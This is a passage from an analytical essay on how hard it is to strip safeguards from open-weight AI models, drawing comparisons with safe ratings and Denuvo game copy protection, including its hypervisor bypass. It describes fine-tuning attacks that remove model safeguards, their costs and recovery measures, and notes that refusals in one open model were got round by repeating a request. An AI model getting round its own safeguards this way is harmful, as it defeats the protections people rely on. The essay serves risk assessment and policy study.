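| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Cards needed | 0 (under ten) | 0 (under ten) | 0 (under ten) |
| Equipment | 3 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) | 2 (a phone) |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 2 |

With separate secrets, the attack scores 13 + 16 = 29 points. This falls in the 25 to 30 band, so the card resists attackers of "moderate" potential. To pass at the highest level, a card must have no known attack that scores below 31. With a shared password, the attack scores 15, one point too few for the card to earn any rating, although the student worked just as hard.

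The point values in the tables are somewhat arbitrary, such as five for an expert and another five for a month's work. Adding them up also hides what would stop a particular attacker. Two attacks can both score 20, one because it needs an expert and the other because it needs a rare machine, but a criminal who employs an expert will find only the second difficult. Still, the tables improve on the safe standards by scoring the repetition of an attack separately. This mattered less for safes, because each one has to be drilled afresh.

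The same tables give an open-weight model a poor score almost regardless of its safeguard. Suppose the developer has published how the safeguard works. Knowledge of the design then scores nothing, and neither do samples, because everyone has the model. Suppose also that removing the safeguard takes more than a month, several kinds of experts and several pieces of custom-built equipment. Finding the attack then scores 5 + 7 + 7 = 19. Anyone with an ordinary computer can repeat it by downloading the stripped model, which adds 2 points for the computer. The total is 21, ten points short of the top level. The tables were written for chips, and nobody should certify a model with them, but the ten-point gap fairly reflects the protection that an open-weight model lacks.

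### What a rating for a model would state

No agreed rating of this kind exists for open-weight models, though benchmarks such as TAMPERBENCH supply some of the parts. An entry in such a rating might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> In a March 2026 test, an engineer who was experienced in fine-tuning and knew how the safeguard worked could alter the weights in any way and give the model documents to read. With 300 million tokens of public text and 100 processor-hours, the engineer recovered 40 percent of the missing ability in the best of 50 attempts.

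Each part of this corresponds to something in the older standards, and without it the result would be hard to interpret.

The attacker's skill has to be high and fairly constant. Safe testers have the safe's drawings, and a model's testers should likewise know the defence and look for the attack it resists least. An automatic search over many training settings helps make results depend less on who did the testing, but skilled people are still needed to invent new kinds of attack.

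A model's rating covers only the attack methods that testers may use, just as a safe's rating covers only the surfaces they may attack. A rating based on fine-tuning alone would have missed how well the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did when the relevant information was in the prompt. Ratings could have one class for fine-tuning and a stricter one for any method or combination of methods, as UL has TL-30 for a safe's door and front face and TL-30X6 for all six sides.

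The data needs its own line because it may be the expensive part. EN 1143-1 separates what the burglar pays once, for getting the tool and learning to use it, from what he pays by the minute. For a model, one can write the first-break cost in the same form:

$$\text{cost} = (\text{processor-hours} \times \text{hourly price}) + \text{cost of data} + \text{cost of skill}$$

If the testers start with a ready-made collection of dangerous texts, they set the second term to zero. That may be realistic if the collection is public. If it isn't, the rating should state that the testers were given it.

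What counts as recovery is harder to define than a hole in a safe. A common way would be to take the model's score on a set of hazardous questions and see how much of the gap to an unprotected model the attack closes:

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{attacked}} - s_{\text{released}}}{s_{\text{unprotected}} - s_{\text{released}}}$$

If the released model scores 30 percent, the unprotected one 60 and the attacked one 42, then r is 12/30, or 40 percent. EN 1143-1 has separate requirements for making a hole big enough for an arm and one big enough to empty the safe, and a model's rating could similarly give the effort needed to raise r to 50 percent and to 90 percent. The testers should also check that the attacked model still works in general. Since r is based on answers to test questions, an attack that recovers 40 percent of the gap may not restore 40 percent of the danger.

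A rating can also go out of date. Elkins and Farrar report that a type of combination lock had guarded government secrets for more than 30 years when advances in technology made it vulnerable. A stricter specification replaced the old one, and the Department of Defense began exchanging the locks on containers already in use. A model's rating may go out of date faster as AI agents improve, and its developer can't replace the safeguard in copies already downloaded.

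### Steps, tokens and dollars

Training steps are a poor unit for comparing attacks, because the attacker decides how much text goes into each one. Researchers like to count them because the training program already does. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens in 10,000 steps, or 30,000 tokens a step. The attacks by Zloczower and colleagues each made three passes through 9,000 examples in 3,375 steps, or eight examples a step. Assuming 250 tokens per example, that is 2,000 tokens a step. Each of these attacks therefore took about a third as many steps as the one by O'Brien and colleagues but used only about 2 percent as much text.

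Counting tokens avoids that problem but leaves out the size of the model. As a rule of thumb, ordinary training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues on 300 million tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A model a hundred times as large would need a hundred times as many operations to process the same text, and at the same price per operation the 200-dollar attack would cost 20,000 dollars. But the larger model may need more or less text to recover. Attackers can also save money by training only a small number of added weights.

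Elapsed time is a worse measure of an attacker's effort than any of these. In a safe test, only two people may work on the safe at a time, so a gang of ten can't open it five times as fast. Training is much easier to split among processors. The attack that took 17 hours on two processors used 34 processor-hours, and with sixteen processors it might take little more than two hours.

Dollars are the only unit in which one can add up computing, data and an engineer's wages and compare the total with an attacker's budget. They are also the least stable unit, because the price of renting a processor changes from year to year and a student with access to a university cluster may pay nothing. A sensible rating would therefore give the measured tokens and processor-hours, the type of processor, and a dated dollar estimate, so that anyone could redo the conversion later.

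### When nobody comes

A safe's rating in minutes is useful because guards can respond to an alarm before the safe is opened. Measuring effort in any of these units doesn't make that possible for a published model. The developer gets no alarm when Anna begins to fine-tune her copy and has no guard who could stop her. R in the formula is therefore infinite, so T can't exceed D + R for any safeguard that takes a finite time to break.

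Anna can also stop whenever she likes, save the partly altered weights, and continue when she has more money or a better method, or give the file to someone else to finish. A burglar who leaves a safe half-drilled can't expect to find it as he left it a month later. A rating of 100 processor-hours therefore measures the total computing time needed, which may be split across many sessions.

The same safeguard could be more effective in a model that the developer hosts itself. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on the company's servers, where staff can inspect the data and close the account. Suppose staff review every training job within 24 hours, and removing the safeguard takes 72 hours of training at the speed the service allows. The safeguard would then hold for two days longer than it needs to. It would have the same rating on downloaded weights, but there the 72 hours of training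 would only add to the attacker's expenses.

According to Elkins and Farrar, US defence rules allowed up to 50,000 dollars in a TL-15 safe and more in stronger ones. Such limits are possible because a safe's class describes the work every burglar faces, and because someone is expected to respond to a break-in. A developer might want a similar rule for how much dangerous knowledge to leave in a model with a given rating, but would have to base it on the resources attackers have, since it couldn't rely on anyone to interrupt an attack.

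## Game copy protection and the weeks after release

A game publisher can't interrupt an attack on a copy it has sold, just as a developer can't stop Anna from training her copy of a model. But the publisher needs its protection to last only a few weeks. A big PC game earns most of its money in its *release window*, the period just after release when advertising is running and the price is highest. A free copy that appears later takes few sales because most buyers have already paid. The makers of Denuvo, the best-known protection for PC games, use this argument to sell it. Kaczmarek (2019) cites their sales director, Elmar Fischer, as saying that initial sales are what matters. Irdeto, which bought Denuvo around the start of 2018, has called the first 14 days the most critical, according to TechPowerUp.

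### Tying a game to one computer

Online shops such as Steam already check that whoever starts a game has an account that bought it. A simple check like this is easy to remove, and Denuvo is partly meant to prevent that. Denuvo is partly DRM itself and partly a wrapper that protects other DRM, though Young notes in *This Dumb Industry* that people can't agree on which it is.

When a buyer first starts a protected game, the software makes a fingerprint of the computer's hardware and sends it to a server. If the purchase is genuine, the server returns a token that works only with that fingerprint. The game keeps checking the computer against the token while it runs, so a complete copy won't work on a friend's computer, which has a different fingerprint.

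Denuvo puts many linked checks in the game because a cracker could find and delete a single comparison, as Bob could with his set-top box. Antipov, in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать*, writes that someone who has taken one mechanism apart still faces hundreds of checks and false trails. Denuvo also translates parts of the game into instructions for an invented processor and includes a program that imitates it. A cracker's usual tools can't interpret these instructions, so he first has to work out what each one does.

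A *crack* removes a protection from the program. Cracking a game protected by Denuvo could take a skilled person months. Repeating the crack on that game then took almost no effort, but the cracker had to redo much of the work for the next game.

### The record from 2014 to 2025

Denuvo's first game was *FIFA 15*, in 2014. Crackers took about a month to defeat its protection, a delay almost unheard of at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. An upgraded version in 2016 held for about a year and a half, and the main crackers nearly gave up. In 2017, cracks on the day of release became normal again. Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation in 2018, and cracking a single game again took weeks or months until crackers caught up in 2019.

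Results also varied from one version of Denuvo to the next. TechPowerUp reported that Denuvo already had a successor ready when the Italian group CPY cracked version 4.8, and that *Marvel vs Capcom: Infinite*, which was already on sale, received the new version in an unannounced update. Version 5.3 lasted about a day in *Hitman 2*, and the crack came out before the official launch because buyers of the special edition had the game early. The publisher of *Rage 2* sold the game with Denuvo on Steam and without it in its own online shop. Pirates took the unprotected copy, and the publisher removed Denuvo from the Steam version two days later.

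From 2020 to 2025 most protected games stayed uncracked, and the rest were usually cracked long after release. *Black Myth: Wukong* stayed uncracked for about a year and a half, according to PC Guru's *A Denuvo beperelte korunk kalózkirályát, de az ugyanúgy folytatja a játékok feltörését* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, only two people seem to have been working on cracking Denuvo in those years, first one known as Empress and then one known as voices38.

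These years are good evidence that Denuvo protected its customers' revenue, but a poor measure of how hard it was to crack. If one person could crack any protected game in six weeks, working on one at a time, he would finish eight or nine a year. A forum user in the TechPowerUp thread *Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Cost Game Publishers 20% in Revenue* counted 25 new Denuvo games for 2022. At least 16 of them would have stayed uncracked that year because he would not have had time for them, even though he could have cracked any one of them in six weeks.

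In a forum thread that includes posts by Encrypt-Keeper, pirates argue about whether games were safe only because cracking groups had lost interest. A reply disputes this with the example of *Resident Evil 4*. Empress cracked it in 2023, but nobody cracked its later updates for three years. When the publisher removed Denuvo in 2026, a group called RUNE released the newest version the same day. If this account is accurate, RUNE was interested all along but lacked the ability or patience to deal with Denuvo. Either way, publishers benefited from a shortage of people who could do the work. A developer of open-weight models can't count on such a shortage, because fine-tuning is a much more common skill.

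### What a crack costs

In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*, University of North Carolina economist William Volckmann estimated how much money the delay saves. He studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, as reported in heise online's *Games*. Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so he inferred sales from the number of user reviews and players, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

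Simply comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games could have been misleading, because crackers might have chosen the most popular ones. Volckmann's solution, quoted by TweakTown, was to "exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If one of two similar games is cracked in week two and the other in week twenty, for reasons unrelated to the games, the second game's sales between those weeks show roughly how the first would have sold without the crack. Volckmann looked for anything about a game that predicted a quick crack and found nothing. Expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked any faster than others.

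A game whose Denuvo protection was cracked in its release week earned about 20 percent less in total than it would have with the protection intact, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss was about 5 percent if the crack came in week six and close to zero if it came in week twelve.

One can estimate the release window from these figures. Suppose a crack takes the same share *p* of sales in every week that follows it. The total loss from a crack in week *k* is then

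$$L(k) = p \times S(k)$$

where S(k) is the share of its revenue that the game would have earned from week *k* onwards. A crack in the release week affects all sales, so S(1) is 1 and *p* is 20 percent. A loss of 5 percent from week six then means that S(6) is 0.05/0.20, or a quarter. The game would earn the other three quarters in its first five weeks. If pirates take a smaller share of sales later on, the first five weeks account for somewhat less than that.

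Suppose a game would earn $50 million if it were never cracked. A crack in the release week would cost $10 million of that, and a crack in week six would cost $2.5 million. Protection is therefore worth up to $7.5 million in the first five weeks, but only another $2.5 million over all the years that follow.

### Fifteen percent or twenty

Press accounts of the study give different averages. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann as saying that a quick crack causes a mean loss of 20 percent. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes him as saying that Denuvo protects revenue by "a mean of 15% and a median of 20%". TechSpot also treats 15 percent as the average share of revenue that Denuvo protected across all the games.

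These figures fit together if 20 percent is the most that Denuvo can save a typical game and 15 percent is what it saved on average, including games that were cracked early. Suppose that, of ten games, six last beyond week twelve and save 20 percent each, two are cracked in week six and save 15 percent each, and two are cracked at once and save nothing. The mean is (6 × 20 + 2 × 15 + 2 × 0)/10 = 15 percent, and the median is 20 percent. The real results were surely less tidy, but the median will be higher than the mean whenever most games survive the release window and some are cracked very early.

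heise online reports the same pair of numbers as the losses of games that were cracked. That is harder to reconcile with the small losses from later cracks, because most of the cracks would have had to come almost immediately. Slashdot's 19 percent is probably the 20 percent figure before rounding.

### Objections to the estimate

Reviews are an imperfect substitute for sales. The percentages are still right if buyers of cracked and uncracked games are equally likely to write a review. But the estimate is too high if the people who switch to a free copy are enthusiasts who would have written more reviews than most buyers, because reviews then fall by more than sales. It is too low if they are casual players who seldom write reviews.

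How soon a game was cracked is also less random than it sounds. TechSpot's account adds that pirates had to be interested in the game. Denuvo's history also suggests that the timing depended largely on the release date, since a game from the summer of 2017 was likely to be cracked at once and one from 2021 was likely to stay uncracked for longer. This helps the study in one way, because a game's release date is unrelated to its quality. But it also means that many of the quickly cracked games come from different years than the ones that held out, so a fair comparison has to account for other changes in the market, including those caused by the pandemic.

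A more serious difficulty for a publisher is that all 86 games had Denuvo. Volckmann compared games whose Denuvo was intact with games whose Denuvo was broken, but a publisher deciding whether to buy Denuvo wants to know how the game would sell without it. Customers who refuse to buy anything with Denuvo are missing from both groups. Some people may also download a cracked copy because they resent Denuvo, when they would have paid for an unprotected game. Both effects make Denuvo look more profitable than it is. RSM's *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, mentions research there suggesting that games with Denuvo get worse ratings. If Denuvo puts off 5 percent of buyers, the average benefit falls from 15 percent to about 10, before subtracting what the publisher pays for Denuvo.

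The benefit is still unlikely to be zero. The loss shrinks steadily the later the crack comes, as one would expect if piracy were displacing sales, and dislike of Denuvo doesn't obviously explain that pattern. The estimated 20 percent loss from an early crack is probably about the right size for big games of that period, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular publisher should buy Denuvo.

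Volckmann saw "little justification" for keeping Denuvo in a game for more than three months. He suggested that publishers remove it after week twelve, when they have little left to lose and might win over customers who dislike it.

### A bypass that runs beneath Windows

In December 2025 a group called MKDev showed with *Persona 5 Royal* that pirates could leave Denuvo in a game and give it false information. This is called a *bypass* rather than a crack. The group used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls the information that all other software gets about the hardware. When Denuvo checks the computer, the hypervisor returns the values that a licensed computer would. This works for every check, so the pirates no longer have to find hundreds of them.

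This greatly reduced the work needed for each new game. A bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* came out within hours of the game's release in early 2026. Bypasses for *Crimson Desert* and *Life is Strange: Reunion* came out on their release days, and one also appeared for *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, which had gone uncracked for a long time. The news site TorrentFreak called the speed and scale unprecedented.

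The bypass is much less convenient for players than a crack. They have to turn off several of Windows' main protections against malicious software, then install a hypervisor, written by strangers, that has more control over their computer than Windows does. An administrator of the forum where many of these releases appear warned that even a hypervisor written without malicious intent might contain a flaw that gave an intruder complete and undetectable access. The early versions also ran slowly or unreliably on computers with Intel processors.

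FitGirl, who repackages pirated games for easy download, at first refused to repackage these bypasses and wrote that no game was worth the possible damage. She changed her position after their developers removed some of the riskiest steps, but she labels the bypasses clearly and has promised to replace them with proper cracks when they become available. TorrentFreak knew of no major incident linked to a bypass. According to Outlook Respawn, many pirates are happy to use bypasses from sites they know, while others avoid them.

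Volckmann's figures come from a period when players usually didn't have to turn off their computer's defences to run a pirated copy, so we can't assume that a release-day bypass costs a publisher 20 percent. Flores reports in *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates* that voices38 completely removed Denuvo from *Requiem* 41 days after launch, in the sixth week. On Volckmann's figures, the loss would have been about 5 percent if everyone tempted by a free copy had waited for that crack, and about 20 percent if they had all used the bypass on the first day. The true figure depends on how many would-be buyers were willing to turn off their computer's defences to save the price of a game.

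### The position in late 2026

Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, told TorrentFreak that the company was preparing new versions for the affected games. He said these would not slow the games down or make Denuvo run at a lower level than Windows. KiriGiri, one of the bypass developers, argued that Denuvo could never reliably detect something running at a lower level than itself.

For some months the pirates seemed to be right. In the spring, Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* reported that every known PC game with Denuvo, apart from a few virtual-reality games, had been cracked or bypassed. Proper cracks were also coming faster. Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours* reports that voices38 released five in about a day and a second cracker released a sixth. But most of these cracks were for older games, whose release windows had closed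 long before.

*Star Wars: Galactic Racer* (released 6 October, according to DSOGaming) may have been a turning point, because it apparently came with a new version of Denuvo that the hypervisor method couldn't bypass. Months earlier, its publisher had removed all mention of Denuvo from the game's Steam page, which Overclock3D's *Denuvo Removed from Star Wars Galactic Racer ahead of launch* took to mean that the publisher had decided against using it. DonanımHaber's *Korsan oyunlara darbe* says that the change to Denuvo has made about 60 games uncrackable, though neither Irdeto nor the game's developer had confirmed the change. Observers had inferred it from the lack of a pirated copy, but that might have another explanation. Irdeto had recently sued voices38 (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026), and the bypass group DenuvOwO had shut down (Tagliaferri,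 *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, 2026).

In November, eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* reported that voices38 had defeated Denuvo in that game less than a month after its release, so "uncrackable" was too strong a description. The game had sold over 4 million copies by then, including console copies, but nobody knows how many more it would have sold without the crack.

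Denuvo therefore seems to be roughly back where it was in 2018. The easy method may no longer work on the newest version, but a skilled person can still defeat it within weeks. By Volckmann's figures, a crack after three or four weeks costs a publisher between 5 and 20 percent of its revenue, so the protection still saves some of the money at stake. Irdeto could recover because there is always another game to protect. Pirates keep the copies they already have, but a publisher with a game coming out next month cares mainly about the newest version of Denuvo.

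### What paying customers put up with

Players complain most about performance. Denuvo's checks and its invented processor take up computing time, and many players report stuttering and lower frame rates. Denuvo has always denied that it slows games down. Outlook Respawn reports that in players' comparisons, the cracked version of *Requiem* ran more smoothly than both the retail version and the bypassed one. We would expect this if Denuvo were responsible, because a bypass leaves it running. But these were amateur tests of one game, and the effect on performance may depend heavily on how carefully each developer adds the protection. Tom's Hardware notes that doing this well takes effort when developers are already rushing to finish.

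Buyers also need authorization from a server to play. Denuvo limits the number of activations, so a person who often changes hardware can run out, and the game must contact the server again from time to time. In April 2026, *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* (Corsetti, 2026) described activation tokens that expire after 14 days. The change was aimed at pirates, but Corsetti expected it to cause more trouble for legitimate buyers, especially those without a reliable internet connection.

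New hardware can also cause problems for copy-protected games. Intel's Alder Lake processors, released in 2021, combine two kinds of core, and some games with older versions of Denuvo were incompatible with them. According to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Denuvo*, Intel had to work with Microsoft and the games' developers on a fix, which players received through updates to Windows and the games.

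Copy protection does its most lasting harm when the servers close. A single-player game that needs an activation server won't run on a new computer once nobody runs the server, which affects archivists as well as buyers. Kaczmarek made a similar point about Steam, whose 125 million users at the time would presumably lose their games if it went out of business. A person with a cracked copy has none of these problems, so once a crack is out, the publisher is selling the less convenient version of its own game.

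Publishers can end most of this by removing Denuvo in an update, and many do. They removed it from *Doom Eternal* and *Devil May Cry 5* around release, and from *Monster Hunter World* and *Resident Evil Village* some time later. This may also save them money, since some reports say Denuvo charges per month or per activation.

Safeguards in open-weight models can also burden legitimate users. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR made one model lose much of its general knowledge, and everyone who downloaded that model would have had the weaker version, whatever they wanted it for. A game publisher can remove copy protection after twelve weeks because it has earned most of the game's revenue by then. A model developer has no similar point at which a safeguard stops being needed, because the harm that people can do with a model isn't concentrated in the weeks after release.

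## The value of delay when harm is not concentrated at release

Twelve weeks of protection saves a game publisher nearly all the sales it would otherwise lose to piracy. The value of the same delay for an open-weight model depends on when people would use the model to do harm.

### Twelve weeks under three harm rates

Let h(t) be the harm per week that people would do with a model, t weeks after its release, if they had a copy without the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard stops all of them until week T and none of them afterwards. The harm it avoids is then

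$$A(T) = \int_0^T h(t)\,dt$$

The table shows what a twelve-week delay achieves under three invented harm rates.

| Harm rate after release | Share of all harm avoided by 12 weeks' delay | Delay needed to avoid half |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every three weeks | 94 percent | 3 weeks |
| Constant for five years, then zero | 5 percent | 2.5 years |
| Doubles every year for five years, then zero | 0.6 percent | About 4 years |

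The first share is 1 − 2^(−12/3), or 15/16, which is about 94%. The second is 12 weeks out of 260, or about 4.6%. The third is (2^(12/52) − 1)/(2⁵ − 1), or about 0.6%, which is small because the rate has hardly begun to grow by week twelve.

Volckmann's results for cracked games roughly fit the first row. Some kinds of fraud might fit it too, if banks close the loophole within weeks. But a person who wants help with a pathogen has no particular reason to hurry, so the second or third row is a better guess for the harms that worry developers most.

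Preventing five percent of the harm can still be worth paying for. If the expected harm over five years is $1 billion, spread evenly over that time, a twelve-week delay avoids about $46 million of it, which easily justifies a safeguard that costs $1 million. Other measures would still have to address the remaining 95 percent.

The formula can overstate the benefit of delay because it treats all harm before week T as cancelled, when attackers may only postpone it. A gang that planned a year of extortion with a stripped model may start that year in week thirteen instead. If all the harm happens twelve weeks later, the delay in the first row prevents none of it. A game publisher doesn't have this problem, because a customer who paid in week two doesn't get a refund when someone cracks the game in week thirteen.

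The formula also leaves out other models and assumes that every attacker defeats the safeguards on the same day. An average weekly rate is an awkward way to describe an epidemic, which either happens or doesn't. Most importantly, the formula fixes h(t) in advance, so it doesn't account for preparation during the delay.

### Adaptation buffers

When harm is not concentrated at release, the best argument for delay is that it gives people time to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, usually because the most advanced models are close to having it, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

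Toner starts from the fact that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. A government that wants to watch the most advanced systems can therefore concentrate on a few big developers, but one that wants to stop novices from getting help with smallpox has to restrict a fixed level of ability that more and more people can afford. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil of a large garden are enough. The research organisation Epoch AI has found that the cost of matching a given level of performance does fall quickly. According to a summary in its *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer's graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

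Toner concludes that governments can't prevent the spread of dangerous abilities indefinitely but can make good use of the time before it happens. They can gain more time by forecasting these abilities earlier or by delaying wide access to them. A tamper-resistant safeguard would be one way to delay access, though her argument doesn't depend on having one. Her examples of how to use the time include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in infrastructure security or biosecurity.

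*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability while treating the ability and who has it as fixed. It distinguishes three points at which to intervene. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive e-mails to a company's staff. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder, for instance by keeping staff names and addresses off the web. *Defence* makes it less likely to succeed, through training or software that warns about suspicious messages. *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards. For example, the company could plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen. All three lower h(t) without changing the AI model.

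A delay can prevent much more harm if defenders use it to prepare. Suppose a model would cause harm at a constant rate of one unit a week for five years, or 260 units in total. A twelve-week delay by itself avoids 12 units. If hospitals, banks and power companies use those weeks to build defences that halve the rate afterwards, the remaining 248 weeks produce 124 units. The delay and the defences together then avoid 136 units, or 52 percent of the total.

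But the safeguard avoids all 136 units only if those organisations would never have built the defences without it. If they would have built them in the same twelve weeks anyway, while under attack, the total without the safeguard would have been 12 + 124 = 136 units, and the safeguard avoids only the first 12. Real cases presumably fall in between. Delay helps because a security team that is dealing with break-ins has less time to rebuild its network. On the other hand, break-ins persuade managers to spend money on defences, and managers may not spend it during twelve weeks without attacks.

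### Whether anyone uses the time

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They say a society may fail to act even when some people know what to do, because others do not understand the danger, institutions lack money or skilled staff, or countries fail to coordinate. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

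A delay of a few months therefore helps only if somebody knows fairly precisely what attackers will soon be able to do, and if people can finish a defence in that time. Those who must put it in place also need the tools, money and authority to do so. Stocking up on masks might meet these conditions. A universal flu vaccine, another of Toner's examples, almost certainly would not, although a few extra months might still bring it closer.

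Computer security has provided a real test of delay. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations its Mythos Preview model so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in roughly the first month. Finding flaws used to be the slow part, but checking, reporting and repairing them now takes longer. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had confirmed repairs to 97 (6 percent). Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic won't release the details that would let others check its claims. His complaint about the data is fair, but a month is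 too short to show how many repairs the programme will eventually produce.

A repair also protects nobody until people install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that most attacks exploit known flaws that victims haven't yet patched, because companies have to test each update and often shut systems down to apply it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published repair to find the flaw. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos model produced its first demonstration attack on a Windows flaw within 31 minutes. Open-weight models can now do similar work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Using the delay to fix software can therefore make things worse for people who are slow to update.

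Defenders have made more progress since the spring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* describes an OpenAI project that prepared patches for 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Press accounts differ on whether all 948 were confirmed flaws. At that price, money is hardly what limits patching, at least for software as important as Linux.

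Access may be a bigger obstacle. ORF Middle East, a think tank, writes that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models best at hacking, and that nobody who draws up such a list can know who will be attacked next. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in its programme. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers still complain that the programme's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models stripped of their safeguards. Open models help defenders too, and the head of Hugging Face says a system that has stopped one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

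### Harm that grows as people learn

A published model's weights don't change, but people get better at using them. They write software that lets the model work on longer tasks, they combine it with other tools, and they share what they learn. Toner acknowledges that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The harm rate would then rise after release, as in the third row of the table, and a short delay would cover only the first weeks, when the rate is lowest.

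It isn't clear how common this pattern is. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats "Black October", a wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October 2026, as the moment when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise. If so, the harm arrived long after people began to worry about it. But a disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and defenders also use AI to find flaws. Lambert himself thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like a sign that the system is working.

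When the harm rate grows over time, preparation by defenders prevents a larger share of the total harm, while the delay itself prevents almost none. For example, if the rate doubles every year and defenders halve it from week twelve onwards, they avoid about 50 percent of the total harm, and less than one percentage point of that comes from the twelve-week delay.

### Another model without the safeguard

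An attacker who can't strip one model may use another. If an equally capable model without a durable safeguard appears in week S, a safeguard that holds until week T avoids at most

$$A = \int_0^{\min(T,\,S)} h(t)\,dt$$

Suppose a safeguard would hold for three years but a substitute appears after six months. If harm occurs at a constant rate over five years, the share of harm avoided falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. If the rate doubles every year, the share falls from 23 percent to just over 1 percent.

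Six months is a realistic figure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag on hacking at six to seven months. For general ability, it found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or six if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one.

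The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. But the difference is small on some tasks. When the firm Vals tested models on simulated company networks, an open DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks and OpenAI's best restricted model completed 81 percent, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. None of these comparisons measures how much models help with biological weapons, where the lag could be quite different.

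These estimates apply to a company deciding whether to publish the weights of one of the world's best models. A company whose rivals already publish models of similar ability has less time before another open model surpasses its own. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest score of any open model in Epoch AI's index when it came out on 1 December 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it eight weeks later, and Kimi K2.6 passed K2.5 within another twelve weeks.

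A substitute matters only if its own safeguards are weak, and at present those safeguards usually are. Safeguards in the open models that AISI tested did little to impede its testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got around the refusal.

The lag also gives a rough estimate of when open models might pose the next problem. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had broken into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively. An older OpenAI model had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so an open model six or seven months behind might match it in March or April 2027. This estimate is loose because AISI warns that the past lag doesn't show whether open models will match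 the latest jumps. The test network also had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which is the kind of work an adaptation buffer gives them time to do.

### Staying above 10,000 dollars for three years

The forum post with the 200-dollar estimate treats safeguards as a way to buy time for other defences. Its author assumes that those defences need about three years, and calculates how expensive a safeguard must be to remove today if removal is still to cost 10,000 dollars at the end. If the cost falls by a factor of d each year, the answer is

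$$C_{\text{today}} = 10{,}000 \times d^{3}$$

The post uses two values of d, one for cheaper hardware alone and one that adds better algorithms. For the algorithms, it uses Epoch AI's estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of three a year.

| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Fall over three years | Removal cost needed today | Multiple of 200 dollars |
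|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 27,000 dollars | 137 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.2 times | 74 times | 741,000 dollars | 3,700 |

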